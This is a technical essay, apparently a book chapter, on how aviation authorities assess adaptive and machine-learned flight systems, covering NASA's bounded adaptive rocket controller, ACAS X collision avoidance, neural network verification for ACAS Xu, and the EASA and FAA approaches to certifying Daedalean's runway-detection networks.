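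Orr and VanZwieten, in *Robust, Practical Adaptive Control for Launch Vehicles*, set out an early version of the rule. The total multiplier is a fixed minimum, k₀, plus an adjustable part, kₐ, which changes as follows:

rate of change of kₐ = a(1 − kₐ/kₘₐₓ)e² − αkₐy − β(k₀ + kₐ − 1)

Here e measures how far the rocket's motion differs from a reference model's, and y measures rapid oscillation in the steering commands. The constants a, α and β set the strength of each term. A sluggish response makes e large, which raises the multiplier, while rapid oscillation makes y large, which lowers it, as in the MH-96. The last term pulls the multiplier back towards 1 when neither problem is present.

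In the early design, k₀ was 0.5 and kₘₐₓ was 1.5, so the equation kept the multiplier between 0.5 and 2. When kₐ reaches 1.5, the first term is zero and the other terms can only reduce the multiplier. When kₐ reaches zero, the oscillation term is zero and the other terms can only increase it. Even a wrong sensor reading therefore cannot push the multiplier outside this range. The version that flew used a revised rule, which kept the adaptive signal between preset upper and lower limits and then smoothed it.

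NASA chose a multiplier so that engineers could relate its effect directly to the gain margin. The upper limit of 2 equals the 6 dB margin that the designers normally required. If the rocket matches its model and has exactly that margin, the multiplier can take it at most to the edge of instability. Orr and VanZwieten allowed designers to set the limit slightly higher, because a failure may weaken the controls so that they need a larger gain. The limits alone therefore do not guarantee stability, and the oscillation term still has to work. That term uses digital filters, which are not subject to the electrical saturation that disabled the X-15's gain adjustment.

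Unlike the MH-96, which continually adjusted itself to stay near the edge of instability, the rocket's adaptive part should do almost nothing on a normal flight. Engineers can therefore check the conventional controller with the usual methods and separately study what happens when the multiplier changes. NASA also kept the option of switching off or removing the adaptive part.

Before NASA tested it on a piloted F/A-18 jet, the adaptive part was the only component of the autopilot design that had not flown, according to *Adaptive Augmenting Control Flight Characterization Experiment on an F/A-18*. Engineers made the jet pitch like the much heavier rocket and flew more than a hundred simulated ascents. In some tests they made one of the jet's structural vibrations unstable, and the adaptive part brought it under control. NASA also commissioned a stability study, because neither the standard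 margin calculations nor large numbers of random simulations were enough for a controller whose gain changes.

The rocket first flew, without a crew, on 16 November 2022, and VanZwieten and colleagues report that the adaptive part performed as intended. Because the ascent stayed within expectations, it showed only that the adaptive part did no harm on a normal flight. The evidence that it could rescue a rocket in trouble still comes from simulations and the F/A-18. NASA also approved the controller itself, so the approval set no precedent under the FAA's rules for airliners. But NASA is responsible for astronauts' lives, and it was willing to trust a controller that changes in flight after engineers had restricted the change to one number with known limits.

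## ACAS X: collision avoidance computed by optimization

Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes dangerously close. Its successor, ACAS X, chooses from the same short list of instructions, but a computer, rather than an engineer, worked out when to give each one. These rules stay fixed in flight, unlike the rocket's adaptive controller, which changes within limits that engineers wrote down.

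### Rules written by hand

TCAS extends the paths of both aircraft in straight lines to estimate how soon they will be closest and how far apart they will then be. If both numbers are small, it compares a standard climb with a standard descent, assuming that the pilot reacts after five seconds and then accelerates at 0.25 g. It picks the direction that gives more separation, then the gentlest rate that gives enough. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains that the full logic is more complicated than this outline because engineers added many rules of thumb to handle noisy sensors, slow pilots and several intruders at once.

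Those rules are hard to change. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that the last version, 7.1, took nearly six years to develop and validate, though it contained only a few changes.

TCAS also depends on pilots doing what its designers assumed. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after TCAS had told one crew to climb and the other to descend. The first crew descended because an air traffic controller had told them to. TCAS could have prevented the collision by reversing its instruction to the second crew, who were following it, but its logic did not allow that. Engineers later added a rule for this situation, but the rule did not cover other situations they had not foreseen.

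### A two-state example

For ACAS X, engineers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory specified a probabilistic model and a set of penalties. The model predicts where the aircraft may be a moment later, given each possible instruction and the chance that the pilot responds late. The penalty is very large for a near mid-air collision (passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally) and small for alerting the crew or reversing an earlier instruction. A computer then finds the instruction with the lowest expected total penalty in each state. It uses dynamic programming, a method from the 1950s that works backwards from the moment of possible collision.

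In an invented version with two states, an intruder is either at the same height as the aircraft or clear of it. They collide if they are at the same height when they meet. The penalty is 100 for a collision and 8 for an alert.

- From the same height, without an alert, there is a 50% chance that the aircraft drift clear by the next step. With an alert the chance is 90%.
- From the clear state, there is a 2% chance of drifting back to the same height, whether or not the system alerts.

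| Steps left | State | Cost of no alert | Cost of alert | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Same height | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | 8 + 0.1 × 100 = 18 | Alert |
| 1 | Clear | 0.02 × 100 = 2 | 8 + 2 = 10 | No alert |
| 2 | Same height | 0.5 × 18 + 0.5 × 2 = 10 | 8 + 0.1 × 18 + 0.9 × 2 = 11.6 | No alert |
| 2 | Clear | 0.02 × 18 + 0.98 × 2 = 2.32 | 8 + 2.32 = 10.32 | No alert |

The two-step rows use the best costs from the one-step rows (18 and 2), so the computer never has to list whole trajectories. The aircraft needs to carry only the last column.

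With two steps left and the intruder at the same height, the best choice is to wait, because the aircraft may separate without intervention. The real calculation produced a similar delay, which surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years. When the two aircraft are at nearly the same height, waiting to see which ends up higher can be better than committing to a direction and having to reverse it.

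In the example, waiting leaves a 6% chance of collision, while alerting at once (and again if necessary) would leave 2.8%. The table still gives waiting as the optimal action because the engineer set the cost of an alert at 8. If that cost were 5, the expected total cost would be 8.5 for waiting and 8.3 for alerting, so the alert would come a step earlier. The table is therefore optimal only for the costs and probabilities that people supplied.

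The full problem may need about 10 million states. Kochenderfer and colleagues solved it in about ten minutes on one thread of a desktop computer, and the resulting table was about 300 megabytes. In flight, the system estimates the positions and speeds of both aircraft once a second, along with the uncertainty in those estimates, and uses the table to look up what to do.

### Tuning the costs

The first table performed badly in ways its engineers had not foreseen. It reversed its instructions nearly five times as often as TCAS, and in one simulated encounter it did so ten times in 21 seconds without resolving the conflict. No rule called for this, and no single penalty looked absurd. The engineers raised the penalty for a first reversal and made the penalty for any further one infinite.

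Holland and colleagues went through nine such rounds in fifteen months. In each round they ran the new table on millions of encounters generated from a statistical model of US airspace, and on more than 100,000 recorded ones that had set off TCAS in normal operations. Specialists also examined hundreds of encounters by hand. TCAS left 3.60% of the near mid-air collisions that would have occurred with no system, and the ninth table left 1.48%, a reduction of 59%. The ninth table also alerted crews about half as often as TCAS and reversed its advisories about a third as often.

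The table can be no better than its model. An earlier version gave 38% more advisories than TCAS when aircraft approached closely spaced parallel runways. The engineers had left such approaches out of the model used for the optimization because they carry little risk unless someone makes a mistake. They went on to develop a variant called ACAS Xo, with separate logic for such operations. (The main version for airliners is ACAS Xa.)

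### Evidence for approval

The European test, which was independent of the developers, showed a smaller improvement. EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) compared ACAS Xa with TCAS in simulated encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours. ACAS Xa was 16% to 24% safer than TCAS when pilots followed their instructions, and about 47% safer when one pilot did not, as at Überlingen. It also gave about 60% fewer instructions to climb, descend or limit vertical speed.

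The American and European figures are not directly comparable, because the traffic differed and the logic had changed in the meantime. But 16% to 24% is the better guide to what European airlines would gain if crews followed the advisories. The gain was largest when a crew did not follow them, which is relevant to the argument about autopilots. Boeing's assessment of MCAS assumed that the pilot would respond promptly and adequately, while the ACAS X model assigns probabilities to many different response delays.

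EUROCONTROL also found that TCAS gave instructions in 97% of very close encounters, compared with 85% for ACAS Xa. However, the encounters without instructions involved aircraft that converged very slowly, and the simulations showed no loss of safety from them. TCAS was also slightly more effective between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft had a collision avoidance system. EUROCONTROL judged ACAS Xa acceptable and recommended monitoring it in service.

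EUROCONTROL generated the encounters for those 30 billion hours, far more than any fleet could fly, from a model fitted to about 12 million hours of radar data. That is about 2,500 simulated hours for each recorded hour. The simulation can combine speeds, heights and angles in ways that no radar recorded, but, like the simulated landings, it can't test anything that its model omits.

Several features of the design made this evidence persuasive. The table is frozen before anyone flies with it, so authorities approve the same table that goes into service. Its output is one item from a short list, such as "level off" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute", which an assessor can score as right, wrong, late or unnecessary. Each encounter lasts about a minute, so simulating millions of them takes little computation. A manufacturer can also adopt a new table without changing any code.

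Traceability is looser than in ordinary flight software, because nobody can link one number among millions to a sentence in the requirements. But anyone who has the model and the costs can repeat the calculation and get the same number, whereas retraining a neural network usually gives different weights.

The consequences of a failure are limited too. The pilots fly the manoeuvre and remain responsible for avoiding other aircraft, and controllers normally keep traffic apart. *Collision Avoidance Systems*, a presentation for the FAA (Maggard, 2023), lists a wrong or missing instruction as a hazardous failure and a false one as major. If a software fault could cause a wrong or missing instruction without warning the crew, developers must meet Level B, one step below the level for functions whose failure could destroy the aircraft. The FAA also accepts a higher probability of such failures than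 it usually does for hazardous ones, because the pilots' lookout and air traffic control also protect the aircraft.

### From standard to service

RTCA, the US standards body, published its specification, *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X)* (2018), in October 2018. Although ACAS X uses a computed table, the specification still runs to 1,366 pages. The FAA's equipment standard took effect on 28 February 2020. ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, adopted *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* (2022) on 7 March 2022, and it became applicable that November. The amendment put the reduction in near mid-air collisions at about 20%.

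Manufacturers were slower. Maggard reported that by September 2023 the FAA had certified no equipment under its 2020 standard and nobody had applied. In Europe, airlines could not use ACAS Xa in place of TCAS until the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/343* (2025) allowed it, from 10 March 2025 according to FlightGlobal.

In February 2026, after an airliner and an army helicopter collided over the Potomac River in Washington, the NTSB (2026) asked the FAA to require ACAS X on new and existing aircraft that must now carry TCAS. The Air Current reported that the FAA agreed to update its standards but did not commit to such a requirement before then.

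### Is it machine learning?

The FAA's AI roadmap cites ACAS X as an existing use of AI and describes it as "weighted risk models developed through machine learning". If that were accurate, regulators would already have approved a learned system for airliners, which would undermine the argument that they need an analyzable rule.

The developers' technical papers do not support the machine-learning label. Kochenderfer and colleagues describe explicit probabilities, explicit costs and an exact method for finding the lowest-cost action in each state of the grid. Holland and colleagues call the result a "computer-optimized lookup table". However, MIT Lincoln Laboratory's conference exhibit, *ACAS X*, says, like the FAA, that the systems use machine learning.

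Engineers computed the ACAS X table by dynamic programming, a method closely related to reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program finds good actions by trial and error, whereas dynamic programming calculates them from a known model without trials. Engineers also fitted statistical models to radar data to generate test encounters, but they calculated the table itself from stated premises. ACAS X is therefore a precedent for approving logic that people did not write by hand, but a weak precedent for approving logic learned from examples.

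ACAS X loosens the first of the argument's conditions, an analyzable control law. Engineers could derive every table entry from the design, but they had to run the simulation to discover that the system could produce ten reversals in 21 seconds. The case relies more on the other two conditions, a bounded task and a good model of the environment.

### Compressing the table into neural networks

Researchers have tried replacing the computed table with a neural network in ACAS Xu, the version for drones. An early prototype advised drones to turn left or right, and its table needed more than two gigabytes of memory, too much for many small flight computers. In *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2016), Julian, Lopez and colleagues trained a network to approximate the table. The network needed about a thousandth of the storage and performed much like the table in simulation.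 The researchers trained it to preserve the ranking of the advisories, since a small error in an advisory's score matters only if it changes which advisory comes first.

A later set used 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory and a time until the two aircraft would lose vertical separation. Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five options, "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side, and the system selects the one with the lowest score. Each network has six layers of 50 units and about 13,000 weights.

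The researchers had a correct answer for every point in the table, which is rare in machine learning. Between those points, however, the network could in principle give any output, and tests cannot cover all of the infinitely many inputs there.

### Reluplex

In 2017 Katz, Barrett and colleagues published *Reluplex*, a method for proving statements about a neural network's behavior on every input in a region. It exploits the simplicity of the network's units, called ReLUs, which each add up their weighted inputs and output the total if it is positive and zero otherwise.

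For a network with a single unit, y = max(0, x − 2), and a score of 5 − y, checking two cases proves that the score is at least 3 for every x between 0 and 4. If the unit is off, y is 0 and the score is 5. If it is on, y is x − 2, which is at most 2, so the score is at least 3.

With 300 units there are 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰, but Reluplex can rule out large groups of them at once when their equations have no solution. It searches for an input that would break the claim, ignoring the on-or-off rule at first. It then repairs violations of the rule and splits a unit into two cases only when the repairs keep failing. If no input can break the claim, it is proved. Katz and colleagues also showed that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in running time in the worst case.

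Reluplex checked ten properties of the drone networks. One was that a network does not choose "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks to which it applied, in about eight hours of total computing time. Another was that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved this for 41 of the 45 networks in about 110 hours and ran out of time on the other four. A third was that a network does not order a new turn when the vertical separation is large. Here Reluplex found a counterexample that random tests might never have hit.

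Verification has since become much faster. Researchers have held a yearly competition for verification tools since 2020, and the collision avoidance networks became one of its standard tests, with a limit of about two minutes per problem. The leading tools solve nearly all of these problems. α,β-CROWN, which won every year from 2021 to 2025, calculates guaranteed ranges for the outputs of each layer. It splits the problem only where those ranges are too wide.

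The competition's problems have also included an image classifier with about 138 million weights, roughly 10,000 times as many as one drone network. The claims proved about such classifiers are much narrower than a drone property, which covers a whole class of encounters. One such claim is that slightly altering some pixels of one particular picture does not change its label. The number of weights alone is therefore a poor measure of progress. The difference in scope will matter for networks that process camera images, whose inputs nobody can describe with five numbers.

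### What the proofs leave out

A proof about a drone's collision avoidance network covers how the network responds to its inputs, whether or not those inputs are accurate. If a sensor reports an intruder on the left when it is on the right, the network may satisfy every proven property and still turn the drone into the intruder's path. MCAS had the same weakness when it responded as designed to a false angle-of-attack reading. Engineers can allow for sensor error by proving a property over a wider range of inputs, but someone must first specify how much error to allow for.

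The arithmetic can also differ, because many verification tools treat numbers as exact while computers round them. Jia and Rinard showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that rounding can make a network violate, on some inputs, a property that a tool has supposedly proved.

A more serious gap is that the ten properties in the 2017 work concern single decisions, while the system's purpose is to avoid collisions over a whole encounter. Bak and Tran tested this directly in 2022, in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*. They assumed perfect sensors, instant compliance with advisories and an intruder that flies straight, and still found encounters that ended in a collision. The networks were research prototypes, so this does not show that the approved ACAS Xa is unsafe, but it does show that a network can be proven to satisfy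 a list of safety properties and still fail to prevent collisions.

Bak and Tran could search for collisions because the task was small enough to specify with two aircraft, a few numbers and an exact definition of failure. OpenAI's 2020 language model, GPT-3, had 175 billion weights, about 13 million times as many as one drone network. Faster tools may partly make up for that difference in size, but someone would still have to state what to prove.

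## Neural networks that find the runway, and the rules proposed for them

The researchers who trained the drone networks had a table with the right answer for every point on a grid, but no such table exists for finding a runway in a camera image, so engineers fit a network to pictures that people have labelled. Daedalean, a Swiss company, built a landing aid for small aircraft this way. It studied how an authority might approve such a system in two projects with EASA between 2019 and 2021 and a year-long project with the FAA that ended in 2021.

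*Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes the work with the FAA, which published the report without adopting it as policy. The report was written for Daedalean, the system's developer, so its judgements of the system's performance are the developer's own. The system's narrow task is to find one paved runway in daylight and work out where the aircraft is relative to it, as the aircraft approaches from 2 nautical miles away to 0.3.

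### Why nobody writes the rule by hand

Writing rules to recognise a runway from the air is difficult. An engineer could define a runway as two long, straight lines that converge towards the horizon, with an even surface between them and a bar across the near end. But a stretch of motorway might fit that definition, and a real runway might not if trees hide a corner or low sun washes out the paint. Each exception needs another rule, which has exceptions of its own.

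Acubed's *How Wayfinder is Using Neural Networks for Vision-Based Autonomous Landing*, from an Airbus project with the same aim, calls handcrafted rules too brittle for unconstrained environments. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that programmers could write the function by hand, as they did before modern neural networks, but say it would be far less accurate than the system needs. It may therefore be possible to express runway recognition in equations, but nobody has found equations that work well enough.

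Most of Daedalean's system is ordinary engineering all the same:

1. A camera on the aircraft takes six images a second, each with about 12 million pixels.
2. One neural network finds runways in the image, and conventional software tracks them from frame to frame.
3. A second network takes a small crop around the selected runway and outputs six numbers that describe its outline, along with an estimate of their uncertainty.
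4. A formula converts the six numbers into the aircraft's position and orientation.
5. A conventional filter smooths the results.

The formula in step 4 is geometry. In simplified form, a runway W metres wide at a distance of d metres appears w pixels wide, and

d = f × W / w

where f is a constant of the camera. The system reads W from a database. Suppose f is 4,000 and a 32-metre runway appears 64 pixels wide, which puts it 2,000 metres away. If the database wrongly gives the width as 30 metres, the formula returns 1,875 metres, and the calculated height is also 6% too low. The angle of the approach stays correct, because both numbers shrink together. An engineer can derive all this without flying, and Daedalean met the same error in a flight test, when a slightly wrong width in the database made the system underestimate distance and height but not the angle.

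Nobody can do the equivalent for step 3. That step uses four neural networks, each with about 2.25 million weights, and the system averages their outputs.

### What the tests found

Daedalean's staff labelled more than 200,000 real images from 14 airports, spending roughly 20 seconds on each, and generated another 30,000 by computer. On 31 March 2021 they flew the system on a Cessna in Florida, with FAA staff on board, and made eighteen approaches over two flights.

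On the first approach, to a runway that was in the training data, the guidance stayed within 0.3 degrees of the GPS track for most of the way. When the pilot deliberately turned sharply, the system lost the runway for a few seconds because the slow onboard computer could search for runways only every 1.4 seconds. Seven other approaches were to two runways at an airport that was not in the training data. The system performed well on five. On the other two, a parallel runway came into view first and the system never locked on to the right one, but its uncertainty estimate was very high and it gave no guidance. Between airports, it briefly tracked a river with two bridges as a runway.

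The second flight continued into dusk. Balduzzi and colleagues report that the system still detected the runway from more than a nautical mile away, but did not engage on the last landing, when the light was well below its stated limits. They also report that the FAA pilots commented that it failed to detect the runway in evening conditions when they could see it themselves. The camera's short exposure made its images darker than the pilots' view.

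Partway through training, the developers measured how accurately the second network located the runway's near end in stored images they had held back. The errors on those images are more informative than eighteen approaches.

| Held-back images | Median error (pixels) | 95% of errors below (pixels) | Errors within the stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-generated | 0.8 | 7.1 | 87% |
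| Random frames from the training flights | 1.6 | 18.3 | 76% |
| Whole approaches, Florida | 1.8 | 12.9 | 63% |
| Whole approaches, Buochs (Switzerland) | 1.1 | 31.9 | 80% |
| Whole approaches, Brno (Czech Republic) | 5.8 | 51.6 | 28% |
| Runways absent from the training data | 17.3 | 312.5 | 27% |

The median error was about ten times larger on new runways than on random frames from familiar ones. Balduzzi and colleagues concluded that the network had overfitted to particular features of the training runways, and that fixing this would require more data, a simpler network or more artificial variation in the images.

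The last column concerns me more than the errors do, because other parts of the system rely on the stated uncertainty.

If the network's uncertainty estimates were accurate and its errors followed a bell curve, about 68% of the errors would fall within the estimated uncertainty. On new runways only 27% did, so the network understated its uncertainty where its errors were largest.

### The missing link between requirement and weight

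The FAA's 2024 roadmap explains where traceability, the chain of links from requirements to code, breaks in a learned system. Engineers normally derive each lower-level requirement from the one above it and explain the reasoning. With a trained network they have nothing to derive at the lowest level, because the requirements there are the network itself. Requirements can be traced from the aircraft to the system to the component, but not to the weights that training produced.

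Under one of Daedalean's sample requirements, the second network must identify runways between 0.3 and 2 nautical miles away. An inspector can trace this requirement to training images taken at those distances. But no particular weight exists because of the requirement, and an inspector who deleted a weight could not tell from the deletion which requirement the network no longer met.

The software that runs the network is conventional, and developers can write and test it under DO-178C. It multiplies and adds, and tests can confirm that it does so correctly. The FAA points out that this evidence shows only that the software implements the network as defined. Failure analysis is also harder, because it requires a list of the ways a component can fail, and analysts may be unable to identify those ways for a network.

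Structural coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests exercised, also loses most of its value. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, note in their 2025 conference paper *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can give 100% coverage. A typical network repeats one short calculation for every unit, as the ReLUs in the drone networks do. Processing one picture runs all of that code, and because some units come out positive and others zero, it also exercises both outcomes of the code's only decision. A network with random weights would get the same score, because coverage does not measure the weights, which determine whether the network behaves well.

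These difficulties apply even to a network that stays fixed after training. A manufacturer must also assure each retrained version, which limits how often it can update the network. A system that keeps learning in service raises a further problem, because it could learn something wrong or unrepresentative between one flight and the next. The FAA thinks such systems may need new regulations, perhaps with recurrent certification, and in 2024 expected them to remain a research topic for more than three years. For systems that stay fixed after training, it thought agreed international methods for highly critical functions might be possible in three to five years.

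### EASA's learning assurance, step by step

EASA proposes learning assurance as a substitute for the missing chain of traceability, which means planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in the learning process so that the finished network meets its requirements and copes with inputs outside the training set. Since nobody can trace the weights, developers would trace the data and the learning procedure instead.

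In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) also sorts AI into four levels by how much it leaves to people. At Level 0, AI processes information without any link to a decision. At Level 1 it assists a person, at Level 2 it takes decisions or actions under human oversight, and at Level 3 it operates with little or no human intervention in real time. These levels are separate from the assurance levels A to E. Daedalean's landing aid is at Level 1 if it shows guidance to a pilot, but moves to a higher level if the same networks, unchanged, steer an autopilot on an aircraft with no pilot.

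Daedalean first defined the operating domain, limiting the aid to approach angles between 2.5 and 8 degrees, visibility above 4 kilometres and a sun more than 5 degrees above the horizon, with runway markings clear of snow. It added limits that a computer can check directly, such as the brightness, contrast and sharpness of the image. But some of the things that make an image difficult are hard to name in advance, so a list of measurable limits can omit them.

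The data requirements are that the images cover the operating domain in realistic proportions and that the labels are correct. Daedalean had one team label the images and another accept or reject whole batches after inspecting a sample, so that inspectors could not correct only the errors they found in the sample. It stored each recording, batch of labels and trained network with a digital fingerprint of the files that went into it. An auditor can therefore trace a network back to the flights that supplied its images, but cannot use these records to find out why the network gives the answers it does.

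Developers must choose their measures of success before training and record every setting, so that someone else can repeat the process. Daedalean's account of training its first network shows why they also need images that the training doesn't use. At first, errors on the training images kept falling while errors on the held-back images rose, a sign that the network was memorising. A simpler network trained on more varied images did badly on both sets. The developers then adjusted the training speed and added more variation until the errors on both sets were low and close together.

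Each such adjustment makes the held-back images weaker evidence, because the developers have now chosen the network partly for its performance on them. EASA therefore expects a third, independent set, the test set, for checking generalization, which is performance on inputs that played no part in development. One of its objectives is for developers to quantify a bound on how much worse the network may perform on such inputs. Developers must also test robustness by making small changes to the input, such as adding noise, and by trying adverse conditions. Daedalean did not collect a test set, partly because of the cost, and used the held-back images instead. Its account therefore demonstrates the procedure only up to the independent test, which would provide the most important evidence.

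Daedalean's developers looked for signs that the network was using the wrong parts of the picture. They blurred one small square at a time and measured how far the calculated position moved. It moved most when they blurred the runway's edges and corners or the horizon. On one approach in Switzerland, however, the surroundings mattered more as the aircraft got closer. This check can reveal that a network depends on, for example, a hangar beside the runway, but it doesn't provide a rule for predicting the network's next answer.

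Engineers then move the trained network to the aircraft's computer, which may need smaller or less precise numbers, and repeat the tests there. They also need a way to detect inputs unlike the training data. Daedalean planned to check the image's quality and to reject an answer when the system's uncertainty estimate was too high. This detector was not ready for the flights in Florida, so the river with two bridges was not a failure of the detector. But the figures for new runways suggest that the uncertainty check could miss some unfamiliar images.

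EASA wants monitoring to continue in service, with recorded data used to investigate incidents and to detect when performance declines or conditions drift away from those in the training data. It also wants explanations suited to the people who use the system. The landing aid makes this easier because it draws the runway's outline over the camera image. If the outline fits and the database is right, the calculated position is right, whatever happened inside the network. A pilot can check the fit at a glance, but an aircraft without a pilot would need an automated check.

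### How many images are enough

The bound that EASA asks for is a matter of statistics. Suppose a network is frozen and has a true error rate p, the chance that it gets a randomly drawn image wrong. Developers test it on n independent images and measure an error rate. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result, limits the chance that the measurement is off by ε or more:

chance ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

For 95% confidence, set the right-hand side to 0.05. To know the error rate to within one percentage point, set ε to 0.01. Then

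n = ln 40 / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 18,400

At Daedalean's rate of 20 seconds per image, one person could label that many in about 100 hours. The formula does not include the number of weights, so it applies equally to networks of any size.

It does assume that nobody used the test images to choose the network. If developers try N networks on the same images and keep the best, they need a guarantee that holds for all N at once, and the requirement becomes

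n = (ln N + ln 40) / (2ε²)

For a hundred candidates this is about 41,500 images, which is still manageable. But training selects from far more networks than that. A network with a million 8-bit weights has 256 to the power of a million possible versions, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 5.5 million. A guarantee that covers all of them would require about 28 billion images, which would take one person about 17,600 years of continuous work to label.

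The larger figure is a worst case. It would let developers rely on the error rate measured on the training images, whatever network the training produced. Networks often generalize far better than this bound suggests, and mathematicians have sharper bounds for particular cases. But the simple bound is uninformative for a network of this size and a few hundred thousand images. With 200,000 images, it allows the true error rate to differ from the measured one by more than 100 percentage points. A separate test set is the practical solution, and 18,400 images seems a modest requirement.

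The formula's sample count is misleading when the images come from video. For the Florida tests, Daedalean recorded about 40 approaches of 90 seconds each at six frames a second, or roughly 20,000 images. If these had been a test set, they would have appeared to satisfy the formula. But consecutive frames show the same runway in the same light from nearly the same place, so if the network gets one wrong it will probably get the next one wrong too. Counting each approach as a single observation gives n = 40, and the margin grows from one percentage point to 21. The effective sample size is somewhere between 40 and 20,000, depending on how long errors persist. Even whole approaches are not fully independent, since 25 of the 40 were to the same runway. For estimating how the system does at an airport it has never used, the relevant sample size is the number of airports tested.

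The same dependence weakens the filter that smooths the network's output. Suppose the network gets 1% of frames wrong. If the errors were independent, a filter could discard isolated mistakes, and the probability of ten wrong frames in a row would be 10⁻²⁰. But if glare or an unusual bridge causes the errors, the first wrong frame makes the other nine likely, and the probability of ten in a row may be only a little below 1%.

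The calculations behind 18,400 and 28 billion both assume that images in service come from the same distribution as the test images, so neither figure covers conditions outside the data. If one test image in a thousand has the sun directly behind the runway, and the network fails on all of these, the failures add only 0.1 percentage points to its error rate. But an aircraft that flies every evening to a runway facing west would meet that condition on most clear days. If the test set had no such images, the network could fail on every one it met in service without affecting the measured error rate.

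Automatic landing faced a similar shortage of test data, and engineers made up for it with simulated landings, using a wind model that the authorities had accepted. Computer-generated images of runways are harder to justify. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that such images do not strictly belong to the operating domain, however realistic they look. In their results, the network's largest errors were smaller on generated images than on any set of real ones, so a developer who relied on generated images would have underestimated those errors.

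### Draft rules and the first applicants

Regulators and manufacturers have agreed for some years that the existing standards leave a gap. A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, examined this gap in SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021). The committee has since been writing a standard to fill it, called both ED-324 and ARP6983.

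According to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), slides from the SAE International and EUROCAE committee for an FAA meeting, the first issue of the draft standard covers only networks that developers train on labelled examples and then freeze. It goes only up to assurance Level C, so an applicant whose safety analysis calls for Level A or B may not use it. A first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee hoped to publish in June 2026. By late October, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. A study of what reinforcement learning would require is due in June 2027.

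In November 2025, EASA published its own proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the European Union's AI Act. In June 2026, it released Proposed Issue 03 of its Concept Paper, which sets out learning assurance, and took comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The new issue adds reinforcement learning, AI based on explicit logic or knowledge, and Level 3 automation, where the human user may be remote or absent. These additions go well beyond the draft standard, but the concept paper is not a rule and only gives applicants early notice of what EASA may expect.

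The preceding issue, which EASA published in March 2024, used Daedalean's landing aid as a worked example. EASA also observed in it that high safety standards were leading some applicants back towards knowledge-based methods. Reliable Robotics and Wisk, which chose conventional software for their pilotless aircraft, fit that description.

The FAA prefers to decide what evidence it needs one project at a time. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency has doubts about the draft standard because it concentrates on how developers build a network, while the FAA wants evidence about the finished product. The FAA has listed the properties it cares about, including the expected error, how much small changes in the input affect the output, and whether the data cover the whole range of valid inputs. Its objection has force because a developer could follow every step of a good process and still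 produce a poor network. But measuring those properties for camera images raises the statistical problems described above.

The FAA's approach has produced at least one agreement. Collins Aerospace replaced a slow calculation of the best cruising altitude with a small neural network, and the FAA approved an issue paper on how the company can show compliance. The function only advises the pilot and is at Level D. The agreement is good evidence that the FAA does not require an analyzable rule for every function on an aircraft. But it is weak evidence about runway detection, because Collins already had an algorithm that could give the right answer for any input, much as the drone researchers had their table.

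Daedalean's first product for certification is PilotEye, which uses a camera and a neural network to look for other aircraft. Its partner Avidyne applied to the FAA in December 2021, according to Future Transport-News' *Behind the Scenes*. Hughes (2023) reported in *The AI co-pilots set to feature on general aviation aircraft first* that Avidyne was aiming for approval that year. In October 2025 the American pilots' association AOPA still described PilotEye as going through certification with both agencies. Destinus (2026) announced in January that it had bought Daedalean for 180 million Swiss francs, and that work on civil aviation would continue alongside defence work.

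Bezzecchi and colleagues had expected EASA to formally approve the first machine-learning applications by the end of 2025. EASA's paper for the Asian and Pacific authorities, written for a September 2026 conference, describes the industry as exploring AI assistance for aircrew and mentions no approved system. The landing aid was still in its design phase when Daedalean and the FAA finished their project.

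### Whether a frozen network can reach Level A

Daedalean's founder, Luuk van Dijk, argued that current safety processes should work mostly unmodified for a frozen network (Head, 2019, *How Daedalean plans to certify its AI-based autopilot*). He expected to need a new method only for the requirements of the subsystem that contains the network. He ruled out learning in flight because he would then have no idea how to prove anything about the network. In a 2025 interview with Alex Scerri, Daedalean's Bas Gouverneur said the company had developed a certification method with both EASA and the FAA.

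The FAA partly agrees, since it expects its existing regulations to be adequate for learned systems. But it finds that the chain of requirements breaks at van Dijk's one exception. How much has to change therefore depends on whether data management and testing can replace that chain, and at which assurance levels.

Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA as accepting, at first, only applications whose learned components are below Levels A and B, the two highest. They add that the standards committee, which includes regulators, has not agreed on any guidance for those levels. The amount of testing needed supports this caution. By the rule of three, test evidence for a rate of one misleading approach in a million would again take about three million independent approaches without a failure, whereas Daedalean's Florida recordings contained 40.

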